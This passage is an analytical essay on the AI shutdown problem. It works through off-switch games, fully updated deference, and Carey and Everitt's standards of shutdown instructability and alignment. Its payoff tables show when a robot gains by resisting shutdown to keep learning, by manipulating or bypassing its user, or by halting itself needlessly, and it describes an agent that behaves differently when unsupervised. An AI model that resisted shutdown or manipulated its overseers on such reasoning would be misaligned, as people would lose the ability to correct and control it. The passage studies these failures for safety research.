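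Carey's robots fail because they have ruled out the truth, and the case for richer models starts there. In a newsletter on Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah reports Russell's reply that a robot should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. The robot could begin with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complex ones when the simple ones explain the data badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but doubts that it is computationally feasible. He also calls it "quite a strong claim" that designers could not even give the robot a reasonable prior.

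This reply deals well with the sign error. When θ = 1, the faulty robot is surprised by almost everything the human says, so if it widened its hypotheses when surprised, it would soon consider that its formula might be wrong. The conflating robot is never surprised, because its hypotheses explain its data perfectly, so it has no reason to add more. Steinhardt and Evans describe the general difficulty, which is that machine learning is good at matching what it can observe but gives less assurance that it has correctly inferred what it cannot observe, such as preferences.

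*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions how likely such failures are. It argues that a request to shut down is good evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic, and stronger evidence if people can express how worried they are. Anyone who expects an agent to resist such a request must assume that it is badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically, and the paper asks for a defence of that assumption. Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way, and emphasis would not help, because its model treats every shutdown command as a mistake. His games show that the guarantee can fail, but he stipulates that one robot in ten has the fault and gives no evidence about how common such errors would be.

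*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* reports that the critique did not lead people to give up on the framework, since any method can fail if implemented wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. A shutdown module can have bugs too, but one that recognises a single command and cuts the power has far fewer places for a mistake than a model of everything a person might want, and people can test it directly by giving the command. Carey therefore has the better argument for stop commands the robot has received. Richer models are still worth having for everything else the robot does, and a designer can use both.

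The harder part of his proposal is ensuring that the robot has no incentive to get around the module. Verifying the module's code cannot establish this, because the incentive comes from the reward function, which is outside the module. In the game with the detour, the hard-coded stop contained no error, but the robot avoided it because of a wrong sign elsewhere.

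## Learning enough to make the command redundant

Even a robot with a sound model of the human may have a reason to get around the off switch, because it values her decision for the information it provides and can often get that information in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their off-switch result assumes the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U, the value of the action to her.

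In the running example at q = 0.4, waiting for a rational human is worth 6, and Δ is 4. Now suppose the robot can learn the action's true value before it moves, by watching her or reading her diary. It then acts if the action is good and halts if it is bad, which is also worth 6 on average. Waiting adds nothing, so Δ falls to 0, and even a small chance of human error can make waiting the worse choice.

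Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* generalizes this into an objection to relying on a robot's uncertainty about its goal to make the robot accept shutdown. A robot has fully updated once it has learned all it can about that goal. People then have nothing left to teach it, so it has no further reason to defer to them.

### Why learning can beat shutting down

Arbital imagines a robot that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. It begins to optimise the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It takes this as evidence that the first function is wrong, which leaves the other two with a probability of one half each. The case for shutting down at this point has three premises:

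1. The robot does not know which of the remaining functions is right.
2. No single outcome does well under both, so a compromise would be poor.
3. People's behaviour depends on which function is right. If the robot shuts down, they will go on to produce something fairly good by that standard.

This can work even if people are less capable than the robot, because they at least pursue the right goal. But the second premise matters, because if one function counts paperclips and the other counts staples, Arbital notes, a universe filled half with each would probably score better on average than anything people would do.

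The objection adds two more premises:

4. Since people's behaviour depends on which function is right, the robot can learn the answer by watching them.
5. The robot can avoid being shut down, learn, and then optimise what it has learned.

Suppose, for illustration, that a compromise scores 40 and human control after a shutdown scores 60. If the robot optimises only one function, it scores 90 if that function is right and 10 if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that it learns the right one.

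| What the robot does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pursues a compromise | 40 |
| Picks one of the two functions at random | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves people in control | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns, then optimises | 90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 80p |

Shutting down is better than either action the robot could take with its present knowledge. But learning first is worth 10 + 80p, which exceeds the 60 from shutting down when p is above 0.625. At p = 0.9, it is worth 82.

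Making the robot consider more possible functions strengthens the case for shutdown over guessing, but not over learning first. With ten equally likely functions, a random pick is worth 18, while human control is still worth 60. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a blog post that explains the dispute, points out that with a million possibilities, people's choices would need to track the right one only very slightly to beat a guess. The value of learning first depends on p, and a robot that can watch people for long enough may reach a high p from almost any starting point.

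### Resisting before it has learned anything

When the programmers approach the button, the robot cannot tell the two remaining functions apart. Based on what it knows then, it should let them press the button. But if it expects a month of observation to raise p to 0.9, avoiding the press is already worth 82 to it. The robot therefore has a reason to override the command now, since shutting down would forfeit both the month of learning and whatever it would have done afterwards.

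Arbital puts this more strongly. If people can predict that the robot will eventually want to run things without interference, a sufficiently capable robot can predict it too, and it should behave as if it had already updated. This claim holds for the decision about shutdown, because the robot expects to prefer carrying on whether it learns the second function or the third, and so can already draw that conclusion. The claim does not hold for the choice between the two functions. A present belief must equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold later, so the robot cannot adopt the second function in advance when it is just as likely to end up with the third.

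A designer might try to prevent this by making the robot believe that it can never learn which function is right. Arbital argues that this would also undermine the case for shutting down. Human control scores 60 under either function only because people would act differently in the two cases, and the robot can observe those differences. If people would do the same thing in both cases and still score 60, the robot could do it too, and probably improve on it. It would then have a compromise worth at least 60 and no need to hand over control.

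The designer could instead make the robot uncertain about something unrelated to human behaviour. The robot would then have no reason to think that people know better. Once it had decided that no observation could resolve this uncertainty, it would maximise the probability-weighted average of the functions, exactly as if that average were its fixed goal.

### If it converges on the right preferences

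Whether any of this is bad for people depends on what the robot learns. If it identifies the right function, it delivers 90, whereas people left to themselves would have reached 60. Refusing to shut down then leaves them 30 better off, and a stop would not be warranted. Arbital accepts this. If designers knew how to write down a starting point from which evidence would reliably lead a robot to people's true values, they could build that robot and let it improve itself. The robot would even be cautious while it was learning, because it could be told, truthfully, that the world is fragile and that it will do better after another month of study.

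Arbital replies that nobody knows how to write down such a starting point. It expects the robot to end up with a goal far from what people value if it begins from any starting point that people can currently formalise. Making the robot uncertain would then achieve little, because it would resist shutdown much as if the wrong goal had been built in from the start. It would also resist any attempt to change its learning rule.

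Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a robot that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but does not know the colour. Its builders point out that it might choose the wrong one, and that if it shuts down, they will fill the universe with things that are at least the right colour. The robot asks for their favourite colour, and once they answer, it no longer needs them. It learned this preference accurately, but colour was the only preference it was built to satisfy.

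The post also includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the objection originated. Russell thinks the paperclip example assumes its conclusion, because it needs a robot that gives the true function a probability of zero from the start. He adds that if the designers ruled out the true function but left in one that was 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

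Yudkowsky answers that the robot doesn't have to be certain before it acts. It stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that, under any rule anyone can now state, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much is gained by having the robot work out what people want. Astral Codex Ten suggested that this merely moves the difficulty from writing down human values to writing down a rule for inferring them. Russell compares the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule would almost certainly be simpler than a full list of human preferences,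 but he argues that a robot with a slightly incorrect rule would not let anyone switch it off to correct the rule.

On the narrower question of shutdown, Yudkowsky's argument is stronger than Russell's. Russell's 99.9 per cent is a reason to hope that an off switch would rarely be needed, but people want one in case that hope is wrong. Suppose the robot puts p at 0.9 when its true chance of learning correctly is 0.5. It calculates that resisting is worth 82, but the true value is 50, which is 10 less than shutting down. The larger claim, that the robot would end up with a disastrous goal, is much less well supported. It depends on how far the robot's conclusions would be from people's values and how quickly the outcome gets worse as that distance grows. Neither Arbital's argument nor the exchange measures these.

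### Asking permission to keep learning

Russell also argues that the off-switch result already covers the option of avoiding shutdown in order to learn. "Keep observing" is an action like any other, so the robot can announce it and let the human decide. He says the robot will wait for her decision unless it is certain what she will decide. In that case, it is indifferent between waiting and doing what she would have chosen. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with the robot going ahead. If it might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line, the usual argument for waiting applies.

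In the example, this works if the human knows something about how the learning will turn out. Suppose p is 0.9 and she can tell whether the robot will learn the right function. She lets it continue if it will, which scores 90, and stops it if it won't, which scores 60. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87, compared with 82 for an override, so Δ is 5. If she cannot tell, and would press the button just as often either way, her press is as unrelated to p as the lightning was to U, and the robot does better to override her.

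Even an informed press may not be enough to make the robot shut down. If only two functions are left and the robot understands from the press that it will learn the wrong one, it can override the command, watch people for a month, and then optimise whichever function it did not infer. This scores 90 every time. With ten functions, ruling out one leaves nine, and a guess among nine is worth only about 19. The robot would then do better to shut down, unless it could find another way to learn which of the nine was right.

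Arbital raises the same difficulty in general terms, asking why a robot that treats the press as evidence would not update on it and carry on. To keep deferring, the robot would have to believe that any conclusion it reached, even after allowing for the press, would be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. Arbital compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told you that you will die in whichever city you choose. Arbital suggests that a theory able to handle such cases might also describe a robot that doubts its own reasoning in the right way, but it does not offer such a theory.

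Russell's answer therefore depends on whether the human can foresee mistakes that the robot cannot foresee or repair. This is plausible while the robot is new and people understand how they built it, but less so as the robot becomes better than they are at predicting its own behaviour.

### Knowing her preferences but not her plans

So far the robot has been learning about values, but U depends on facts as well. Suppose a garden robot has learned that she likes the lawn watered at noon unless she has guests. Watering is worth +10 on an ordinary day and −10 if guests are about to sit on the grass, and the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of guests. Watering at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Waiting for her verdict is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she knows whether she has invited anyone and will stop the robot if she has. Δ is 2, although the robot has nothing left to learn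 about her preferences. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent with a settled goal will treat human oversight as a drawback, but it similarly excludes agents that expect people to correct their errors in pursuing that goal.

The robot could also learn the facts without her. If it can read her calendar, Δ falls to 0 again. But her guests may change from day to day, so the robot has to keep finding out who is coming, whereas it can learn how she feels about wet grass once because that will probably stay the same. It can therefore need her knowledge of the facts long after it has stopped needing her to teach it her values, as long as she knows things it cannot easily look up.

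### When the robot knows something she does not

The robot may also have information that the human lacks. In Garber and colleagues' Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, each player sees only part of the situation, and the human makes the best choice she can with what she knows.

Their File Deletion Game, in which an assistant has code that works on only one version of the human's operating system, has the following payoffs:

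| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Her system is version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her system is version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. She knows the row and the assistant knows the column. If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she allows it. Across all four cases, the pair earn an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

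They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best any pair of policies can achieve. The incentive to wait shows why:

| What the assistant has | Run it at once | Ask her | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| New code | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

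With old code, her verdict is the opposite of the correct one. She is perfectly rational, but Theorem 1 assumes that she knows U, so it does not guarantee that her decision is correct here.

Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing her can matter even if it raises her payoff in the model, because that payoff may leave out some of what she cares about. Suppose running old code on version 2.0 is really worth −6 to her, but the assistant believes it is worth −1. The assistant never asks about old code, so she gets no chance to object, and the same policy gives her an average payoff of (3 − 6 + 0 + 5)/4 = 0.5. An assistant that declined to run old code at all would have given her 1.25.

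#### Why telling her more can backfire

Making the human better informed might seem to be the obvious remedy. Garber and colleagues prove that more information can never lower the payoff of the best joint plan, but it can make that plan include less waiting. In a second version of the game, her system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is one of two types:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
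| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for her to allow the code only on version 2.0. This earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, she can tell 1.0 from 1.1, and allowing type B on 1.1 becomes worthwhile. But allowing everything on 1.1 would also let through type A, which does harm there, and stopping everything on 1.0 would block type A, which helps there. The best plan is now for the assistant to run type A without asking and let her judge type B. The pair then earn (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or about 1.33. If the assistant kept asking about both types, they would earn about 1.17.

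Making the assistant less informed can also backfire. In another of their examples, an assistant that fixes bugs asks its user when there are few or some bugs and acts alone when there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases.

### Why a few messages can reduce deference

If the assistant in the File Deletion Game could send one of two messages, it could tell the human which code it has. It would then always ask, she would always answer correctly, and they would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average. In general, when the assistant can tell her everything it knows, at least one optimal plan has it always wait for her answer. This guarantee can fail when it can tell her only part of what it knows.

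Garber and colleagues show this with an assistant that has one of three pieces of information and a human who has one of four. For example, the assistant could know the type of code, two types being rare and one common, and the human could know which of four versions of her system she has. In the table, each payoff is already multiplied by the probability of that type of code. The payoff of common code on version 3 is 1.5 here instead of their 1. With their number, always asking ties with the plan they describe as best, and the change makes their plan better.

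| | Rare code 1 | Rare code 2 | Common code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Version 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Version 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Version 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The four versions are equally likely, so the average payoff is the sum of the entries where the code runs, divided by four.

- **No messages.** The assistant always asks. She cannot tell which code it has, so she allows it only on version 4, for an average of 30/4 = 7.5.
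- **Two messages.** The assistant uses one message for each rare code and runs the common code without asking. She allows rare code 1 on versions 1 and 4 and rare code 2 on versions 2 and 4, which contributes 15 each. The common code runs everywhere and contributes 9.5. The average is 39.5/4 = 9.875.
- **Three messages.** Each code has its own message, so the assistant always asks again. She now blocks the common code on versions 1 and 2, which raises its contribution to 11.5 and the average to 41.5/4 = 10.375.

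If each rare code occurs 5 per cent of the time, the assistant asks every time with no messages, 10 per cent of the time with two messages, and every time with three.

With two messages, the assistant could ask about the common code only by giving it the same message as one of the rare codes. If the common code shared a message with rare code 2, she would have to give the same answer for both. She would allow them on versions 2 and 4, and the overall average would be 39/4 = 9.75. The assistant does slightly better by keeping the two messages precise and letting the common code run unsupervised. Before there were any messages, asking about the common code did not make any other question less precise.

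This effect arises partly because she understands what a question means. In the File Deletion Game, she can work out from the assistant's policy that it asks only about new code, so she learns from being asked that the code is new. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who judges each request as if the assistant asked at random. They think she is more realistic, partly because finding the best joint plan can be computationally intractable. Giving her more information, or the assistant less, can still lead the assistant to wait less. Giving her more can now also lower the payoff, so an assistant that serves her may have a reason to keep her less informed.

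A designer who wants the assistant to keep asking should therefore let it explain its situation fully, and a partial improvement in how much it can explain may make matters worse. She must also be able to use the explanation. Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that leaving shutdown to people works well only if they can judge when it is needed and act on that judgement. They may find the system hard to assess, or keep it running because they enjoy the benefits. An assistant that foresaw either failure would expect her decision to be less useful, however much it had told her.

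## Stopping when told and stopping when it is warranted

An assistant that always asks still depends on people to answer well. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt therefore set two standards for the agent and the human together. Shutdown instructability requires the agent to stop when the human tells it to, the human to give that instruction when she should, and the stop to do no harm. Shutdown alignment requires only that the agent stop whenever continuing would be worse for her, whether or not she has told it to.

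Instructability requires a robot to stop when told to, while alignment requires it to stop when stopping is warranted. A robot that halts because it predicts a stop command has not yet received one to obey, so it can only hope to meet the alignment standard. To do so, it must have correctly predicted that stopping is better for the human, not just that she will press the switch.

### A chatbot that can manipulate its user

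Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot whose designers trained it to keep a user talking for as long as possible. The user is equally likely to enjoy or dislike the conversation. Continuing it is worth +1 to her if she enjoys it and −1 if she dislikes it, and ending it is worth 0.

The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user before she decides whether to end the conversation. Manipulation reverses her request, so she asks to stop if she is enjoying herself and to continue if she is not. After she makes her request, the chatbot chooses whether to obey or do the opposite, for instance by opening a new window when she closes the old one.

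If the chatbot obeys her without manipulating her, the conversation continues only when she enjoys it, which is worth 1/2 on average. If it manipulates her and then inverts her instruction, the two reversals cancel out, so the conversation again continues only when she enjoys it, and this policy is also worth 1/2.

In the exact statements of the standards, H = 0 means that the human asks the agent to stop, and H = 1 means that she asks it to carry on. S = 0 means that the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created, and S = 1 means that it keeps running. U is the utility the human ends up with, and U₀ is the utility she would have had if the agent had shut down. I is everything that determines her request, which in the example is her taste and whether the chatbot has manipulated her. All probabilities and averages are under the policy the agent actually follows.

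### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent is certain to shut down if she asks it to.
- Vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then H = 0. She asks for a stop whenever, given what she knows, the agent's policy is worse for her than shutdown. The agent must ensure this with probability 1.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does her no harm on average.

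Here do(H = 0) means setting her request to "stop" from outside, whatever she would have said. An obedient agent must therefore be ready to stop even in situations where she would never ask. A weaker version, obedience "on distribution", covers only the requests she actually makes and requires that P(S = 1, H = 0) = 0. A policy that combines this weaker obedience with vigilance and caution is *weakly* shutdown instructable.

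Without the caution condition, a robot could make itself indispensable by making it worse to stop the robot than to leave it on. Suppose a robot has rewired a house so that the owner loses 5 if it stays on and 10 if it is switched off. A vigilant owner need not ask for a stop, because stopping would be worse. Caution applies only on average, so a robot may still be dangerous to stop on some occasions if stopping it leaves her better off on enough others.

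The three conditions guarantee that the agent's policy is worth at least 0 to the human (Proposition 6). Whenever stopping would be better given what she knows, she asks for it and the agent obeys, so she gets U₀. Otherwise, she expects at least as much as U₀. Her average is therefore at least E[U₀], which is at least 0 by the caution condition.

Obedience alone does not guarantee a net benefit. A chatbot that manipulates its user and then obeys her continues only when she dislikes the conversation, which gives an average utility of −1/2. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly shows that responsiveness to human control and net benefit are logically independent in general. Some definitions require less than obedience. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) acknowledges that an agent can meet the paper's definition while resisting shutdown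 for a time, even by improperly influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

Instructability still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If its work as a whole leaves them better off, a vigilant human need not stop it. Soares and colleagues' informal definition of corrigibility would count this as a failure because it prohibits any attempt to manipulate people. Instructability concerns the agent's behavior rather than its intentions, so it is easier to test without access to the agent's internals. It also depends on the human, so the same agent may be instructable with an attentive owner but not with a careless one.

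### Stopping without a command

Shutdown alignment keeps the condition that triggers vigilance but changes who has to respond:

if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then P(S = 0 | I) = 1.

If the agent acts on a predicted shutdown command, the human no longer has to ask it to stop. A comment on *the shutdown problem three theorems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where the human cannot ask. An agent has hidden its shutdown button and then notices that everybody is unhappy but nobody can reach the button. The commenter thinks the agent should probably press the button itself, with probability 1.

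An agent that is certain to stop in a given case delivers exactly U₀ in that case, so stopping cannot be better than what it does. The definition therefore amounts to requiring that E[U | I] never be lower than E[U₀ | I]. Here is how the chatbot's possible policies compare (all of them are cautious, because ending the conversation is worth 0):

| Policy | Obedient | User is vigilant | Shutdown aligned | Average utility |
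|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone, obey | yes | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| Leave her alone, invert | no | yes | no | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, obey | yes | no | no | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, invert | no | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| Always stop | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

Carey and Everitt use the policy in the fourth row to distinguish the two standards. This chatbot infers from her reversed request what she really wants and stops when it should, so it is shutdown aligned, but it does the opposite of everything she says.

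The chatbot's user counts as vigilant even though she asks for the wrong thing every time. Vigilance requires her to ask the agent to stop only when its actual policy would be worse than stopping, and this chatbot stops without being asked whenever she dislikes the conversation. Disobedience is the only reason it is not instructable. So the vigilance condition rules out manipulation only when the manipulation leaves a harmful policy unchecked.

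### When an aligned agent must also obey

Every instructable policy is shutdown aligned (Proposition 9). A vigilant human asks the agent to stop if stopping is better given what she knows, and an obedient agent then stops.

The converse is false, as the inverting chatbot shows. Theorem 10 gives four conditions under which a shutdown-aligned policy is at least weakly instructable:

1. The agent does not shut down every time.
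2. Its own decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. It is uncertain. If she may be asking for a stop, or failing to ask for one she needs, then it is possible that stopping is better for her.
4. It is cautious.

An agent that meets the third condition can never rule out that a request to stop is warranted, so to be sure of stopping whenever it should, it must stop whenever she asks. The inverting chatbot meets the other three conditions but not this one. It knows that it has reversed her request, so when she says "stop" it is certain that she is enjoying herself.

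(As printed, the formula for the third condition has a problem if it evaluates U under the agent's actual policy, as the definition of alignment does. An aligned policy is never worse than stopping, so the condition could hold only if she never asked for a stop. The explanation above compares stopping with carrying on, which fits the paper's description in words.)

The theorem yields only weak instructability because alignment constrains the agent only in situations that can arise. If the human would never ask for a stop on a Sunday, an aligned agent might be built to ignore Sunday requests, and nobody would find out until something unforeseen made her ask.

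An assistance-game agent, which simply maximises her utility, is shutdown aligned under four conditions of its own (Proposition 18):

1. It knows her values by the time it decides whether to stop.
2. Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. She never asks for a stop when carrying on is better.
4. It knows everything else that influences her request.

Such an agent has all the information she has, so it can tell when stopping is better for her, and it stops because its goal is to do what is best for her. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The inverting chatbot is aligned even though it violates the third condition by making her ask for a stop exactly when she is enjoying herself.

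The first condition describes a robot that has nothing left to learn about the human's values, so it has little reason to wait for her. Proposition 18 therefore protects her warranted stops but gives her commands no authority of their own. In the chatbot example, an assistance-game agent has no reason to prefer the respectful policy to the inverting one, because both earn 1/2, the maximum possible.

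The two results are compatible when the agent learns the human's values from her request. In the off-switch game with a rational human and an uncertain robot, the robot learns from the command "stop" that the action is bad, so stopping when told is the same as stopping when warranted. Carey and Everitt say that an assistance game can lead to instructability in this way, but that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

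### If she changes her mind

The respectful chatbot and the inverting one differ in what happens if the user comes to want something else. The researcher Alexander Turner proposed a test for this, which he called non-obstruction. Take a set of possible changes in the human's values, each with the change in her behaviour that would accompany it, and keep the agent's policy fixed. The policy is non-obstructive if, after every one of these changes,

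E[U] ≥ E[U₀].

In other words, she is never worse off on average than if the agent had shut down.

Suppose the user no longer cares about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to obey her. She makes the same requests as before, but now gets +1 if it does what she asked and −1 if it does the opposite. (Carey and Everitt do not state these payoffs, but the payoffs reproduce the paper's figures.) The inverting chatbot always does the opposite, so it yields −1. A forced shutdown would match her request half the time, so it yields 0 on average. The inverting policy is therefore obstructive, although it was shutdown aligned under her original values (Proposition 15). The respectful policy yields +1.

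Turner suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents, and Michael Dennis commented that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Theorem 14 partly confirms this. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human vigilant wherever she was vigilant before.

Even a rare act of disobedience fails the test. Suppose the agent would ignore a stop request in one unlikely situation, and the human's values change so that she would ask for a stop in that situation and lose α if the agent ignored her. However unlikely the situation is, a large enough α makes the agent's policy worse than shutdown. Carey and Everitt use this argument to justify requiring obedience even to requests she would never currently make.

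The theorem does not require caution. The robot that rewired the house could pass the test, because leaving the robot on is still better than switching it off.

The test changes the user's values without letting the agent respond, which a defender of alignment could call unfair. The chatbot would obey if it noticed that she now wanted obedience. But the test is useful because agents sometimes fail to notice such changes. The vacuuming robot that learned its owner's taste over 100 days did not notice that a baby had moved into the study. An agent that obeys can still stop when it is wrong about the user's new values, whereas an aligned agent behaves well only while its knowledge is up to date.

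### Manipulating an operator and misreading her

An appendix to *Human Control* describes an assistance-game agent that harms its operator because it is wrong about how manipulation affects her. The operator is equally likely to want the agent off, working on task 1 or working on task 2, and she tells it which. Doing the task she wants is worth 1, doing a task she doesn't want is worth −1, and being off is worth 0.

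The agent can first manipulate the human, which earns it a bonus if it ends up doing a task but shifts her answer along the cycle "off, task 1, task 2, off". The answer moves one step in one version of the game and two in another. If the agent knows which version it is in, it can undo the shift and work out what she wanted.

Suppose the agent expects one step but the answer moves two:

| What she wants | What she asks for | What the agent does |
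|---|---|---|
| Off | Task 2 | Task 1 |
| Task 1 | Off | Task 2 |
| Task 2 | Task 1 | Shuts down |

It gets every case wrong. It keeps working both when she asks it to switch off and when she really wants it off.

An agent that does not manipulate her and does what she asks earns 2/3 in both versions, because it never needs to know how manipulation would change her answer. Carey and Everitt report that the manipulating agent expects more than 2/3 but gets −2/3 if it assumes the wrong version. However, the printed payoffs set the bonus at a full point, so a wrong guess earns 0 rather than −2/3 and is no worse than shutdown.

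The example works again with a smaller bonus. If the bonus is half a point, manipulating is worth 1 when the agent is right about which version it is in and −1/3 when it is wrong. The agent then manipulates her once it is more than 75 per cent sure of the version. The robots in Carey's earlier games also did harm because of a wrong model, but this agent needs its model only because it distorted an answer that was accurate to begin with.

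Indifference methods can fail on vigilance, whereas the assistance-game agent can fail on obedience. *Causal indifference*, a refinement of utility indifference, has the agent plan for both possible instructions as if its actions could not affect which one arrives. The agent therefore prepares for a stop and avoids building agents that will not shut down. But in another of Carey and Everitt's examples, where the task rewards manipulation, agents using either form of indifference manipulate the operator and then obey the resulting request.

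Carey and Everitt also propose imposing the standard directly, by having the agent choose the best policy for its task from among those that are obedient, cautious and ensure vigilance. This works by definition if any such policy exists. But checking vigilance and caution exactly requires the human's true utility function, and an agent that had it would need instructions much less. They therefore suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, which could help her be vigilant, and penalizing large or irreversible effects, which could promote caution.

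### Needless halts

The always-stopping chatbot in the earlier table satisfies shutdown alignment because it stops in every case where it should. It also stops whenever it should not, and earns 0 when it could have earned 1/2. Carey and Everitt explicitly allow an aligned agent to be "over-cautious", so an agent that stops itself needlessly does not fail the standard by doing so.

Suppose a robot halts whenever it predicts a stop command, and ninety of its hundred predictions are wrong. It loses the benefit of ninety good actions, but none of these halts violates shutdown alignment, however weak the evidence for them, because a robot violates that standard only by failing to halt when it should.

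Instructability does not rule out the problem either. An agent that always stops is obedient, and its user always counts as vigilant because the agent's policy is never worse than stopping. If stopping is harmless, the agent is also cautious and so meets the definition of instructability. Theorem 10 excludes indiscriminate shutdown, but only as a condition for deriving one standard from the other.

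Where stopping is harmful, shutdown alignment is more permissive than instructability. Carey and Everitt mention a system that runs an electricity network and might be dangerous to switch off directly. If it shut itself down every morning and caused a blackout, it would still be shutdown aligned, but it would not be cautious and so would not be instructable. The guarantee that an aligned policy is worth at least 0 to the human (Proposition 8) therefore also requires caution.

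A standard that tolerates needless halts makes sense as a minimum safety requirement, since a missed stop can do far more damage than an unnecessary one. But it can't determine whether a particular self-halt was a good decision, because that depends on what the robot gave up by stopping, which the off-switch game counts and these definitions leave out.

### When nobody is watching

Carey and Everitt concede that instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical, and they give this as a reason to consider alignment. They cite *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of test environments that includes an "absent supervisor" problem. In this problem, an agent is punished for stepping on a certain tile only if a supervisor is present, but the evaluation counts the penalty either way. The 2017 paper compares an agent that steps on the tile only when the supervisor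 is absent to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

The concession is right about an agent that relies on its owner to notice every problem. In the example of the cleaning robot that may leak while its owner is asleep, suppose a night's cleaning is worth +10, an unchecked leak is worth −100, stopping at once is worth 0, and the robot leaks one night in five. If it carries on even when it leaks, leaving it running is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 a night. A vigilant owner has to switch it off before she goes to bed, so she gets no cleaning.

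If the robot halts itself whenever it leaks, a night is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. She can now leave it on while she sleeps and still count as vigilant, because vigilance takes the robot's own halts into account. If the robot would also obey any stop she gave, it is shutdown instructable with nobody watching. An agent that can recognise some warranted stops for itself therefore needs less supervision to be instructable than the concession suggests. A robot can meet both standards by halting on its own judgement and still obeying every command to stop.

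The robot doesn't have to catch every leak. If it misses a fraction m of them, a night is worth 8 − 20m, which is positive as long as m is below 0.4. But both standards have a weakness, because they compare averages given what the owner knows, and a sleeping owner does not know about the leak. A robot that let two leaks in six flood the kitchen would still satisfy both standards, even if it had detected those leaks and could easily have stopped.

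A robot that detects a leak can also wake her. In Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, an agent must not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops this requirement because encouraging people to stop an agent may be desirable when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Once awake, she can decide whether to give the stop command that the robot could otherwise only predict. Deciding how often to wake her is a problem of using limited human attention, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats as separate from the problem of learning what people want.

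Even an owner who sleeps soundly still has to do some supervising. She needs a reasonable estimate of m to know whether she can leave the robot on. She cannot get one from the robot's records alone, because they omit the leaks it failed to detect, so she has to check the kitchen floor in the morning.

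## Should a robot halt itself on a confident prediction?

The leaking robot was right to halt itself because it had detected a leak. A robot that halts because it predicts a stop command has weaker grounds. The prediction may be wrong, and even if the person would have given the command, stopping may not be better for her. Whether the robot should halt depends on what it loses if it is wrong and what else it could do.

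### What a wrong forecast loses

In the running example, suppose that the action is really bad with probability 0.6 and that the human errs 5 per cent of the time. A robot that knows this waits, which is worth 3.5. A robot that believes q is 0.99 halts itself and gets 0, and one that believes q is 0.01 acts and gets −2. Other stakes change the size of these losses and sometimes their order:

| | Wait | Self-halt | Act at once |
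|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome −10, shutdown harmless | 3.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Bad outcome −100, shutdown harmless | 0.8 | 0 | −56 |
| Bad outcome −10, shutdown worth −5 | 0.55 | −5 | −2 |

When the bad outcome is −100, a robot has to be far more overconfident before it overrides her. It acts only if it believes q is below about 0.005, so it would still wait at 0.01. A robot that believes q is 0.001 acts and gets −56, whereas a needless halt now loses only 0.8.

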